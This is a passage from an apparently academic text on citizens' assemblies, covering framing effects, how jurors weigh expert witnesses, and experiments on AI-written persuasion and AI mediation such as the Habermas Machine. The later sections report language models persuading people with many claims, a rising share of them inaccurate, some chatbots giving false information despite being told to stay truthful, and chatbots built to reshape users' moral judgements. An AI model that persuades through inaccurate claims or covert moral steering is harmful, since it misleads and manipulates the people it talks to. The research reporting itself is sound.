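Another of Druckman and Nelson's results makes Ballot 2 look more open to framing. When they questioned their participants again about ten days later, the effect of the articles had faded even among people who had not talked to anyone. Members heard Murray at the start of March and voted seven weeks later, so the effect of his framing could have worn off. But the organizers asked them to reread his paper, and Laffoy summarized it immediately before the discussion.

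Members can also encounter competing ways of framing the question outside the assembly. Carolan saw that some members were following the debate about the Assembly on Twitter, and that the same points came up in its discussions. This may have been the easiest way for members to hear that some lawyers thought the danger of deletion was exaggerated, though organizers usually treat such outside influence as a problem because members are supposed to judge the evidence presented to them.

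A mixed conversation does not settle which frame deserves more weight. Discussion in Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups cancelled the effect of the two articles, but people who cared about free speech could still think the groups had reached the wrong conclusion. Mixed conversation also does not help people notice an assumption that both sides share. Pro-life and pro-choice speakers could disagree about every row of the final ballot without questioning whether a table of reasons and time limits was the right way to regulate abortion. Hearing more frames can also make it harder to keep the facts straight, as the Irish experiment before the blasphemy referendum suggested.

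The direct way to measure steering is to give members of the same assembly different programmes. Laffoy's staff could have given half the tables Murray's paper and the other half a paper by a lawyer who thought the risk negligible, compared their votes on Ballot 2, and then brought everyone together for a final discussion and a binding vote. With about 45 members in each half, only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more would have stood out clearly from chance, so the test could have detected only strong steering.

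## How members judge expert witnesses

Few members of the 2016–18 Assembly could have checked Brian Murray's advice on deleting the abortion clause against the case law. The rest had to decide how far to trust him. Members face the same problem with most expert testimony because a weekend is too short to learn constitutional law or obstetrics.

Members who cannot check an expert's claim can still consider whether the expert explains it clearly, admits gaps in their knowledge, or stands to gain from the result, and whether other experts disagree. These signs are all useful, but any of them can mislead. Good speakers are sometimes wrong, people with something to gain are sometimes right, and experts who trained together may share a mistake.

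### Three juries on wind farms

Some of the best evidence on how members use these signs comes from three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in the Scottish towns of Coldstream, Helensburgh and Aberfeldy in the winter of 2013–14. Recruiters did not tell people the subject in advance, which reduced self-selection. The 47 jurors had to propose principles for wind farm decisions.

On the first Saturday, each jury heard five witnesses, one to explain the background neutrally, two in favour of wind farms and two against. Each spoke for 10 to 15 minutes. The jurors then prepared questions in small groups and put them to the witnesses. Two or three weeks later, the jurors met again without the witnesses to write their principles.

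Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, interviewed the seven witnesses and compared their accounts with the project's records of the jurors. The jurors found the background witness helpful but questioned his neutrality. Their trust also depended on how a witness handled questions, especially when two witnesses gave conflicting answers. In their own discussions, the jurors tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed. They mostly asked for facts and explanations, and seldom reacted emotionally.

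The witnesses had a much lower opinion of the jurors. Four of the seven doubted that jurors could learn much in the time, and one thought they had learned nothing. Each witness also trusted his own evidence but not his opponents'. Some called the academics "loose cannons" who answered to nobody, while others accused the industry's speakers of always following the company line.

This distrust probably helped the jurors, since a witness can catch an opponent's mistake that no lay person would notice. But it helped only if an opponent was there to respond. The organizers had asked to see the witnesses' slides in advance, but nobody sent them. Ragne Low, one of the four researchers, had managed the juries, so the favourable picture of the jurors comes partly from an insider.

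Drury, Elstub and colleagues (2021), in *Deliberative Quality and Expertise*, analysed transcripts of the second Saturday and found that jurors treated evidence differently depending on its subject. They argued with the experts about economics. One juror said that "you can make your facts and figures mean anything". A group in Helensburgh wanted electricity bills to show what wind power cost each household, and a group in Aberfeldy pointed out that turbines might drive away tourists.

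On health and the environment, jurors mostly asked for clear, unbiased facts and hoped these would settle the matter. When one Aberfeldy group tried to say whether wind farms made neighbours ill, somebody suggested "not proven", which was then a possible verdict in Scottish courts. The group went on calling for clear information. Some jurors asked who had paid for the research, and a few rejected climate science outright, but Drury and colleagues found little of the back-and-forth they saw when jurors discussed economics.

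The researchers suggest several reasons. Jurors knew about bills and local business from their own lives, and on the first Saturday they had asked fewer questions about health and the environment. Only the opponents of wind farms had presented evidence on local harm to health and wildlife, whereas jurors had rival claims to compare on jobs and costs. The juries were not an experiment, so the researchers cannot tell which reason mattered most.

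Jurors and witnesses agreed that good evidence should be clear and simple but also represent the complications fairly. These demands conflict, because a witness who is honest about uncertainty gives a less clear answer than one who leaves out the doubts. Jim Sheehan was honest about uncertainty in his testimony to the Convention about the children of same-sex couples, and a more confident speaker might have impressed some members more.

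### Where expertise runs out

One juror in Aberfeldy imagined a wind farm that would make the government £82,000 but was opposed by 82 percent of the town, and said the town's opinion should count for more than the money. No economist could refute this, because it is a claim about who should decide. Members need witnesses much less on such questions. A doctor knows far more than members do about how a pregnancy may harm a woman's health, but her training gives her no special authority on whether the law should let the woman end the pregnancy.

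The philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed a similar division of labour, in which citizens choose the aims of policy and experts work out how to achieve them. Roberts and colleagues side with the political theorist John Parkinson, who objects that citizens rightly care about the means as well. For example, if the aim is to allow abortion after rape, whether a woman should have to convince a doctor or a police officer that she was raped is also a moral question, even though the procedure looks like only a means to that aim.

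The 2016–18 Assembly's programme separated facts from values fairly well, with a session on ethics that had speakers from both sides. The separation was harder to maintain when members had to decide how much legal risk to accept. The constitutional lawyer David Kenny considers this a political judgement, but a lawyer who calls the risk "serious" has partly made it for the members.

The Scottish jurors sometimes made the opposite mistake and expected facts to settle a question of value. Even perfect data on turbine noise would have left them to decide how much noise a neighbour should have to put up with.

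### Delivery and repetition in the climate sessions

The Irish Assembly spent two weekends on climate change in the autumn of 2017. It heard from 15 experts and six people who described their own experience, such as a man who had got his colleagues to recycle and save energy. Muradova, Walker and Colli (2020), in *Climate change communication and public engagement in interpersonal deliberative settings*, asked why some speakers' proposals reached the ballot paper and others did not.

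The researchers rated recordings of the talks using a handbook for people who write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. It advises speakers to be confident, talk about the real world, connect with what matters to the audience, tell a human story, start from what they know and use good pictures. The researchers then listed each speaker's proposals and scored them from 0 (absent from the ballot) to 3 (on it almost word for word).

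The study had too few speakers for an ordinary regression to be reliable, so it used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of traits that successful speakers shared. The version that separates experts from other speakers produced four combinations, and some speakers fit more than one.

| Combination that went with success | Speakers who fit it |
|---|---|
| Effective delivery, and other speakers repeated the proposals | 8 |
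| Expert with effective delivery and many proposals | 6 |
| Non-expert with effective delivery and few proposals | 2 |
| Non-expert with few proposals, which other speakers repeated | 2 |

One of the non-expert speakers had set up an organization that gave surplus food to people in need. All four of the speaker's proposals were about food waste, which nobody else mentioned, and two of them reached the ballot.

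Muradova and colleagues conclude that effective communication is necessary but not sufficient for success. However, the last row of their results does not include effective delivery, which contradicts the claim that it is necessary. The analysis sorts 21 people into 16 possible combinations of four traits, so some patterns would probably appear by chance. The combinations scored 0.61 on a measure where a score near 0.5 means that they explain failure about as well as success. Two coders also agreed only half the time on one of the six principles.

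The researchers also acknowledge that they could not judge the quality of the arguments. Effective speakers may have succeeded because their proposals were better, and the rating partly measured content, since it rewarded concrete examples. The outcome is an imperfect measure of what members thought. Laffoy and her advisers drafted the abortion ballots from members' suggestions, and if they did the same for climate change, their judgement also affected which proposals survived.

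Members have good reason to take notice when several speakers independently make the same proposal, because it is more likely to be sensible. But people also tend to believe what they hear often, and speakers who work in the same field may repeat one another's ideas. The most repeated proposals were general ones such as wind energy and electric vehicles, which may simply have been prominent in Irish debate already.

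### The Assembly and the parliamentary committee

The parliamentary committee that took up the Assembly's report on abortion also questioned legal and medical experts, which allowed a rare comparison of citizens and politicians hearing evidence on the same subject. *Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* (Suiter, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) compares the discussions in the Assembly's plenary sessions with those in the committee.

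The researchers measured cognitive complexity, a concept from psychology that describes how many sides of a question a person distinguishes and how well she connects them. Someone who says only that abortion is killing, or only that it is a woman's right, shows less complexity than someone who thinks both the woman and the foetus have claims and explains how their relative weight changes during pregnancy. The researchers expected deliberation to make discussion "deeper", with arguments that had several facets, and "wider", with more room for other people's views.

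The Assembly's members showed a deeper, more complex grasp of the subject than the committee's members did. The committee was a more combative and strategic setting, and experts and politicians adjusted how they spoke to suit it. This suggests the setting affects what lay people can learn from a witness. An expert who expects a hostile politician to seize on any concession has a reason to leave out the doubts that would help a listener judge the evidence.

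The comparison is less informative about the members' abilities. Most members never used the microphone, so the plenary sessions mainly recorded the more confident ones. Politicians were speaking to voters as well as to witnesses and may have understood more than they chose to say. Suiter and colleagues had also predicted that the Assembly would do better, and several of them had worked with the Irish assemblies. The result could still be correct, but complexity measures how people reason, not whether they are right. A nuanced argument can lead to a bad conclusion, and a person who simply sees that something is wrong would get a low score.

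### Disputes over balance

Anti-abortion groups thought the Assembly's witnesses and format favoured change. A spokeswoman for Love Both, a campaign to keep the Eighth Amendment, said members had too little time to deliberate and the recommendations had been decided in advance. Mary Laffoy, the chair, defended the process before the parliamentary committee as "fair, balanced, impartial", according to The Journal's *'Fair, balanced, impartial'*.

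The two sides partly meant different things by balance. On the campaigners' day, the organizers paired opponents, so Doctors for Choice spoke straight after Doctors for Life Ireland, and Atheist Ireland straight after the Catholic bishops. In the legal and medical sessions, balance meant hearing from Laffoy's impartial experts.

Her approach makes sense where experts largely agree, because giving a small minority half the time would make a settled question look open. But the choice of subject can favour one side even when the testimony is accurate and impartial. A talk on Irish women who travel to Britain for abortions draws attention to the hardship the ban causes, while one on foetal development draws attention to what the ban protects. Members can notice a biased witness much more easily than a missing subject.

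The complaint about balance is stronger against the parliamentary committee. It heard 34 expert witnesses but invited only one campaigning group, Termination for Medical Reasons Ireland, which wanted the law changed. Three members who opposed abortion refused to sign the report and published their own, which criticized the committee's procedures and focus, according to the Hansard Society's *Bridging representative and direct democracy*.

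Researchers answered such criticism partly by citing members' good opinion of the discussions, but the most detailed survey of members' views on the evidence comes from a later assembly. The *Evaluation Report of the Irish Citizens’ Assembly on Gender Equality* (Suiter, Park and colleagues, 2021) found that 94 percent of the members surveyed at the end felt they had heard a broad range of opinions. On a scale from 1 to 10, members' average rating of their own knowledge of gender in the constitution rose from 4.9 to 8.1. One man said he used to groan at calls for gender quotas but had found reasonable arguments for them.

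These figures are a poor measure of whether the evidence was balanced. The organizers replaced 37 of the 99 members along the way, and those who remained at the end were probably more satisfied than those who left. The secretariat also paid for the evaluation, and the researchers point out that the topic was not very polarizing. Nobody tested what members knew, so a member who had confidently learned something false would have counted as a success.

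Suiter, Park and colleagues suggest that future assemblies could add a bias review group, as a citizens' jury run by an Irish patients' organization had done. Such a group would be a better check than a survey if it included people from each side, since campaigners know which arguments should be presented. The gender assembly had an academic summarize the 246 public submissions, which gave members some access to arguments the organizers had not chosen.

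Involve's *Generative learning*, part of a set of British standards for citizens' assemblies, calls for balanced, accurate and comprehensive evidence. Under this standard, witnesses should support the members' discussion without leading it, and members should choose some of the evidence or witnesses themselves. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether organizers meet such standards. Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, found no detailed and transparent account of how organizers choose experts.

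Feminist critics of the abortion sessions thought the programme instead favoured doctors and lawyers over women who had needed abortions. The organizers added the six women's recordings only after members asked to hear from people the clause had affected. Critics such as Máiréad Enright are right that these women knew things no doctor could have told the members, such as what it was like to arrange a secret trip to England. But each woman could speak with authority only about her own experience, and members also needed to know how common it was.

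### Personal testimony on same-sex marriage

The Convention heard live personal testimony from people including adult children of same-sex couples and a gay opponent of the change. Members could check neither these accounts nor Sheehan's research, and it is harder to cross-examine people about their childhood than about a study.

A single story can disprove a sweeping claim. If someone says that children always suffer without both a mother and a father, one adult who grew up happily with two mothers refutes it. But her story cannot show how such children do on average, because campaigners look for speakers whose lives support their case. To learn that, members needed research of the kind Sheehan described, whatever its limits. Similarly, the gay opponent's testimony showed that not all gay people wanted the change, but not how many agreed with him.

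Personal testimony is also evidence about what is at stake, which matters to a moral judgement. A member may know that the law treats same-sex couples differently but not understand what that means to a family until someone tells her. Many people would count that understanding as part of grasping the moral question. In interviews after the gender equality assembly, some members said that personal stories had helped them understand the reality of inequality and see other people's points of view.

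The danger is that members may trust a speaker because she resembles them. One of the Scottish witnesses said that to win people over to community-owned turbines he would send somebody who had known nothing about the subject until recently and had then developed a successful project, rather than an expert in a suit. The juries heard no such speakers, whom some other witnesses thought unqualified. A member of the Irish Assembly went further in comments on the climate sessions: "Lock the scientists away and get the practitioners to the forefront".

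Nobody can say how much the personal testimony contributed to the marriage vote, because the researchers surveyed members only on the Saturday and Sunday mornings. Surveying them after each session, or asking those who changed sides which speaker they remembered, would have given some idea.

### When the witnesses agree

Members seem to judge expert evidence best when witnesses disagree. The Scottish jurors questioned the economic claims on which they had heard both sides. James Fishkin, the inventor of the Deliberative Poll, has observed that people feel freer to think an issue through for themselves once they learn that experts disagree.

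Members tend to follow experts who agree with one another, at least in the few cases where the agreement is visible. In the Irish pilot of 2011, attending made a clear difference to members' views on only two questions, and the economists had agreed on both. In the climate sessions, proposals that several speakers made tended to reach the ballot. Members were not necessarily wrong to follow the experts in either case, because a lay person usually has good reason to believe independent experts who agree.

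Members may struggle to spot a mistake that all the experts share. The witnesses may all be clear, sincere and disinterested, so every sign that members rely on would mislead them. More questions may not help, because each witness will confirm what the last one said. Members would have to fall back on their own experience, something they had read at home, or a stubborn feeling that the conclusion was wrong. For example, a citizens' assembly on compulsory sterilization in 1927 could easily have heard many distinguished authorities speak in favour of the practice.

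None of these studies tested what members do when all the witnesses make the same factual mistake. Researchers could give some juries such a panel and others a panel with one dissenter who corrects the mistake, then tell everyone the truth. If the dissenter made a large difference, organizers would have good reason to look for one even when almost all experts agree. The same experiment on a moral question could measure how far members follow a united panel, but researchers could not mark the members who followed it as mistaken.

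## Experiments with arguments written by AI

The signs assembly members use to judge a witness are less useful when an AI system wrote the argument. The system can easily produce clear prose, it will add modest caveats if its user asks for them, and readers usually cannot see who instructed it or why.

AI could write the arguments that assembly members review, summarize what members said, or supply background facts. Most experiments on arguments written by AI involve one person chatting with a chatbot, while most trials with groups use AI to summarize or to answer questions.

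### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, averaging nine minutes, with a model that argued for one side. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings.

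The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by nearly 12 points. In the version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* accepted by *Science*, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about three points more.

The researchers then tested how developers or campaigners could make a model more persuasive. Using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Further training of a finished model mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The team also built a reward model, a second AI system that predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the listener, and sent the reply with the highest score. This raised a small, freely available model from about six points to nine,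 roughly the same as the older version of GPT-4o.

The models also received eight different instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, moved opinion less than the instruction only to persuade. That doesn't show that moral arguments fail to persuade, because the issues were mostly ordinary policy questions and the models may have been bad at reframing.

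The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Of the 466,769 claims that were fact-checked, 81 percent were rated mostly accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were rated mostly accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began opposed, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

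The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model told to produce more facts may run out of true ones that support its case. An assembly with fact-checkers, as the French Convention had, could catch many of these errors. Fact-checkers help less against a one-sided selection of true claims, which only someone who knows the other side's case is likely to notice.

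### Personal information

Members of an assembly hear an argument together, so nobody can tailor it to each of them. This would protect them if tailoring accounted for much of AI's persuasiveness, as an experiment with GPT-4 at first seemed to show.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without it, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than human opponents.

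Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it had personal information. Their *Author Correction* (September 2026) fixed a calculation error, which changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07, and withdrew the claim. The experiment had only 50 debates in each of its 12 versions, too few to establish or rule out a benefit from tailoring.

Much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 0.4 points from using personal information. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hearing an argument in a group therefore probably gives people little protection in this respect, because one argument written for the whole room would be almost as persuasive as arguments tailored to each person.

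### AI against expert persuaders

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven early studies with 17,422 participants and found AI and human persuaders about equal, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. But seven of the 12 comparisons tested a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used models of the GPT-3 generation.

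Newer models do much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy issues. The elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three debaters later returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. The effects in the table are relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

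| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

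Assemblies already limit how long witnesses speak, and organizers can also limit the length of briefing papers. These limits would probably remove the special advantage of AI-written arguments, but the slowed-down AI still matched elite debaters, who are more persuasive than most witnesses.

The participants' inability to spot errors is more worrying. They were hardly more likely to suspect the AI of making things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Scott Alexander feared that lay readers can't judge whether a case is sound from whether it convinces them, and these participants were close to that position on factual accuracy. However, they had no opponent to correct the AI, whereas the jurors who considered wind farms in Scotland heard witnesses from both sides.

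### Voters, and how long the effects last

People who know that an AI is trying to persuade them can still change their minds. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants knew the chatbot's purpose, according to Nature Asia (2025). In the American experiment, with more than 2,300 participants, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, AIhub reports. Video advertisements usually have a smaller effect.

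The chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates were more likely than the others to give false information, even when researchers told them to stay truthful, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. If an assembly let both sides prepare their cases with the same AI system, one case might be more accurate than the other for reasons unrelated to which side was right.

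Most of the effect of such conversations wears off. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When 2,782 participants in the expert comparison were questioned again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Organizers could let an argument's influence fade by leaving several weeks between it and the vote, as the Irish Assembly did with the legal advice on abortion. But members may forget good reasons as well as bad ones, and a briefing paper they take home renews whatever influence it had.

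### Ratings of AI moral advice

Moral conclusions have no answer key, so researchers have instead asked people how good AI's moral reasoning seems to them.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. Participants tended to rate GPT-4's evaluations as more virtuous, trustworthy and rational, according to the British Psychological Society. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that university undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and argues that participants were responding to GPT-4's style.

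Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

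Comparing GPT-4o with a professional answers the objection about undergraduates but not the one about style. A columnist also has to entertain readers, which may lower the ratings for thoughtfulness. A high rating for correctness shows only that the advice struck people as correct, and the ratings would look the same if lay people could not tell good moral reasoning from well-written moral reasoning.

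### Changing people's moral judgements

Other experiments suggest that AI can change what people think is right, in whichever direction its designer chooses.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarian ones, which judge an act by its effect on overall well-being. The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots. Participants judged the dilemmas alone a week beforehand, again right after discussing each one, and alone two weeks later.

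A person who refuses to harm somebody in a dilemma may care a lot about rules or little about consequences. To separate the two, the researchers used process dissociation, which compares dilemmas where the harm prevents something worse (useful harms) with dilemmas where it doesn't (pointless harms). The utilitarian score, U, is the share of pointless harms a person rejects minus the share of useful harms they reject. The deontological score, D, is the share of useful harms they reject divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects 90 percent of the pointless harms and 50 percent of the useful ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

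Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and left the other score roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that participants had internalized the principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts without adopting any general principle. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to views on social and political policies, which is better evidence of a deeper change.

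*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot made the same people more lenient about some acts and stricter about others. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how wrong various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. The chatbot argued for leniency about acts a person had rated above five and for strictness about acts they had rated below five. Ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after arguments for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after arguments for strictness. Both shifts were slightly larger two weeks later, while ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms hardly changed.

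The chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale. Extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway, which could explain some of the shift, as in the Finnish experiment on immigration. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled this out. Because participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, they also conclude that participants did not notice the manipulation. But people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still not find it especially convincing.

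A third team tested the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one person or, in another version, pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that 32 percent of participants reversed their judgement on diverting the trolley after reading an AI's counterargument, and 37 percent reversed theirs on pushing the man. These reversals after a single counterargument suggest that many lay judgements on such cases are not firmly held.

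### Whether the reasons matter

If people adopt moral advice without looking at the reasons for it, their agreement does not count as a review of those reasons. Two studies reached different conclusions about whether people do this.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which advice on a moral dilemma influenced people's judgement whether or not it came with an argument. The proposed explanation is that people find dilemmas a burden and will take any advice that relieves them of it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, reports that AI recommendations with reasons influenced people about as much as human social pressure did, and that recommendations without reasons had less effect.

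Even the second result is only partly reassuring. In interviews, many participants who had seen the AI's reasons mentioned its supposed access to humanity's ethical norms and its freedom from emotional bias. They may have taken the reasons as a sign of competence, as people do when a human expert gives a good lecture, instead of examining them.

An assembly might do better than the participants in these experiments, who mostly faced one AI alone, with no rival speaker and nobody to talk to afterwards. In Druckman and Nelson's experiment, conversation between people who had read opposing one-sided articles cancelled the articles' effect. It is unknown whether such conversation would also cancel the effect of a moral argument from AI, and it could do so only if members also heard a good case against the argument.

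### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI system for summarizing members' own opinions is the Habermas Machine. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching consensus. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published the original experiments in *Science* in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works.

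1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A reward model predicts from each member's opinion how much that person would agree with each draft, which gives a predicted ranking for every member.
4. The system holds an election with these predicted rankings. It uses the Schulze method, which chooses the draft that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if one exists.
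5. Members see the winner, or a few leading drafts to rank, and write criticisms.
6. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members choose again.

In the 2024 experiments, the process ended after one round of criticism and took about 15 minutes per question. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, who took minutes rather than seconds to produce them. Revised statements won more approval than first drafts, and groups ended less divided than they began. The researchers repeated the experiment in a "virtual citizens' assembly", a sample that matched the British population, and again found that groups' positions converged on some questions.

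Unlike in the Irish assemblies, members of the virtual assembly sent their opinions and criticisms to the machine instead of talking to one another, and the procedure had no stage for hearing witnesses. The experiment therefore tested how well AI can write a statement that a group will accept.

Like the persuasion system that Hackenburg and colleagues built, the Habermas Machine generates a batch of candidate texts and uses a reward model to pick one. The persuasion system picks the text most likely to change a listener's mind, while the Habermas Machine picks the one that members are most likely to endorse. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the high approval. Selecting for approval suits a group looking for common ground, but this approval is poor evidence that members thought an argument sound, since a vague statement can also please everybody.

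The machine can also shift the balance between majority and minority views. Its first statements weighted them in proportion to their numbers, but after members' criticisms it gave the minority more weight. This may well improve a compromise, but it would not improve a report of what an assembly concluded unless readers knew about it. Tessler and colleagues want developers to build explicit principles of fairness into such systems and to check continuously that the statements follow from what participants wrote.

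### Other ways of handling members' opinions

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to convey people's experiences as well as their positions. An AI interviewer talked to participants for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on workplace issues such as the minimum wage. A language model then predicted how much each person would support a proposal and picked out relevant passages from the interview. Other participants could explore the results on a map and listen to recordings.

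In a randomized experiment, 181 online workers saw decisions that went against their own preferences. Those who used the map trusted the decisions more and understood others' views better, but they were not consistently more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them. For an assembly reviewing arguments, more trust is useful only if the decision deserves it, and the experiment did not measure whether the decisions were any better.

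*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant suggested ways to rephrase messages during divisive online conversations. People whose partners had the assistant reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Unlike a chatbot told to persuade, the assistant did not change people's policy positions, perhaps because its task was to improve the wording of what they already wanted to say.

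### Trials in Finland and Germany

Two teams have used AI in ordinary mini-publics. In the winter of 2025, a pilot Citizens' Assembly on Energy Consumption in Finland used generative AI to help members write their joint statement. *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, lists the intended tasks, which include formulating questions for experts and summarizing, prioritizing and editing members' arguments. Maija Setälä, a member of the team, also worked on the Finnish immigration experiment.

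When an AI edits a sentence, members can easily check the result against what they meant. Its ranking of arguments is harder to check, because an argument ranked low may drop out before anybody notices. Organizers had similar power over the Irish Assembly's "ancillary recommendations", and an AI system would take over part of that power.

The German trial used AI to supply facts. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a mini-public on democratic participation in a mid-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia, the first in Germany to offer members a purpose-built AI system. Political and computer scientists at the University of Wuppertal put the information the experts had provided into a database, and members could ask the chatbot about it at any time.

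Limiting the chatbot to the experts' material gives members an alternative to a commercial chatbot whose sources nobody has chosen, but any gaps in that material will also appear in its answers. At the Irish Assembly, such a chatbot would have used Brian Murray's paper to answer questions about deleting the abortion clause. A member who asked five times would have received the same legal opinion each time, and might have taken the repetition for confirmation.

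Both teams relied on surveys and observation, and the German team also interviewed participants. These methods can show whether members found the tools useful. To learn whether AI changed members' conclusions, the researchers would also need to study similar groups that worked without it.

### Who would join an assembly that uses AI

AI could change an assembly's conclusions by changing who agrees to come. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people chosen to match the German adult population. Each person read about six tasks involved in running a discussion, such as summarizing contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to human facilitators.

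People were less interested in joining when AI did the task, and they expected a worse discussion. These effects were smaller among people who saw benefits in AI or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and larger among those who worried about its risks. The survey asked about hypothetical events, and the Irish pilot of 2011 showed that interest in such events is a poor guide to attendance.

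If the pattern holds for real invitations, though, an assembly that advertised its use of AI would attract members who trust AI more than the public does. This would be a minor problem in an assembly on town planning, but in one convened to judge arguments from AI, it would skew the membership on the trait that matters most. Selecting members so that their attitudes to AI match the public's, as Climate Assembly UK did with attitudes to climate change, could correct for it.

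Distrust of AI as an organizer does not seem to keep people from being persuaded by arguments it writes. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, participants recognized GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time, and those who thought they were debating an AI agreed with their opponent more than those who thought they were debating a human. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because it argued well.

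### The case these studies leave out

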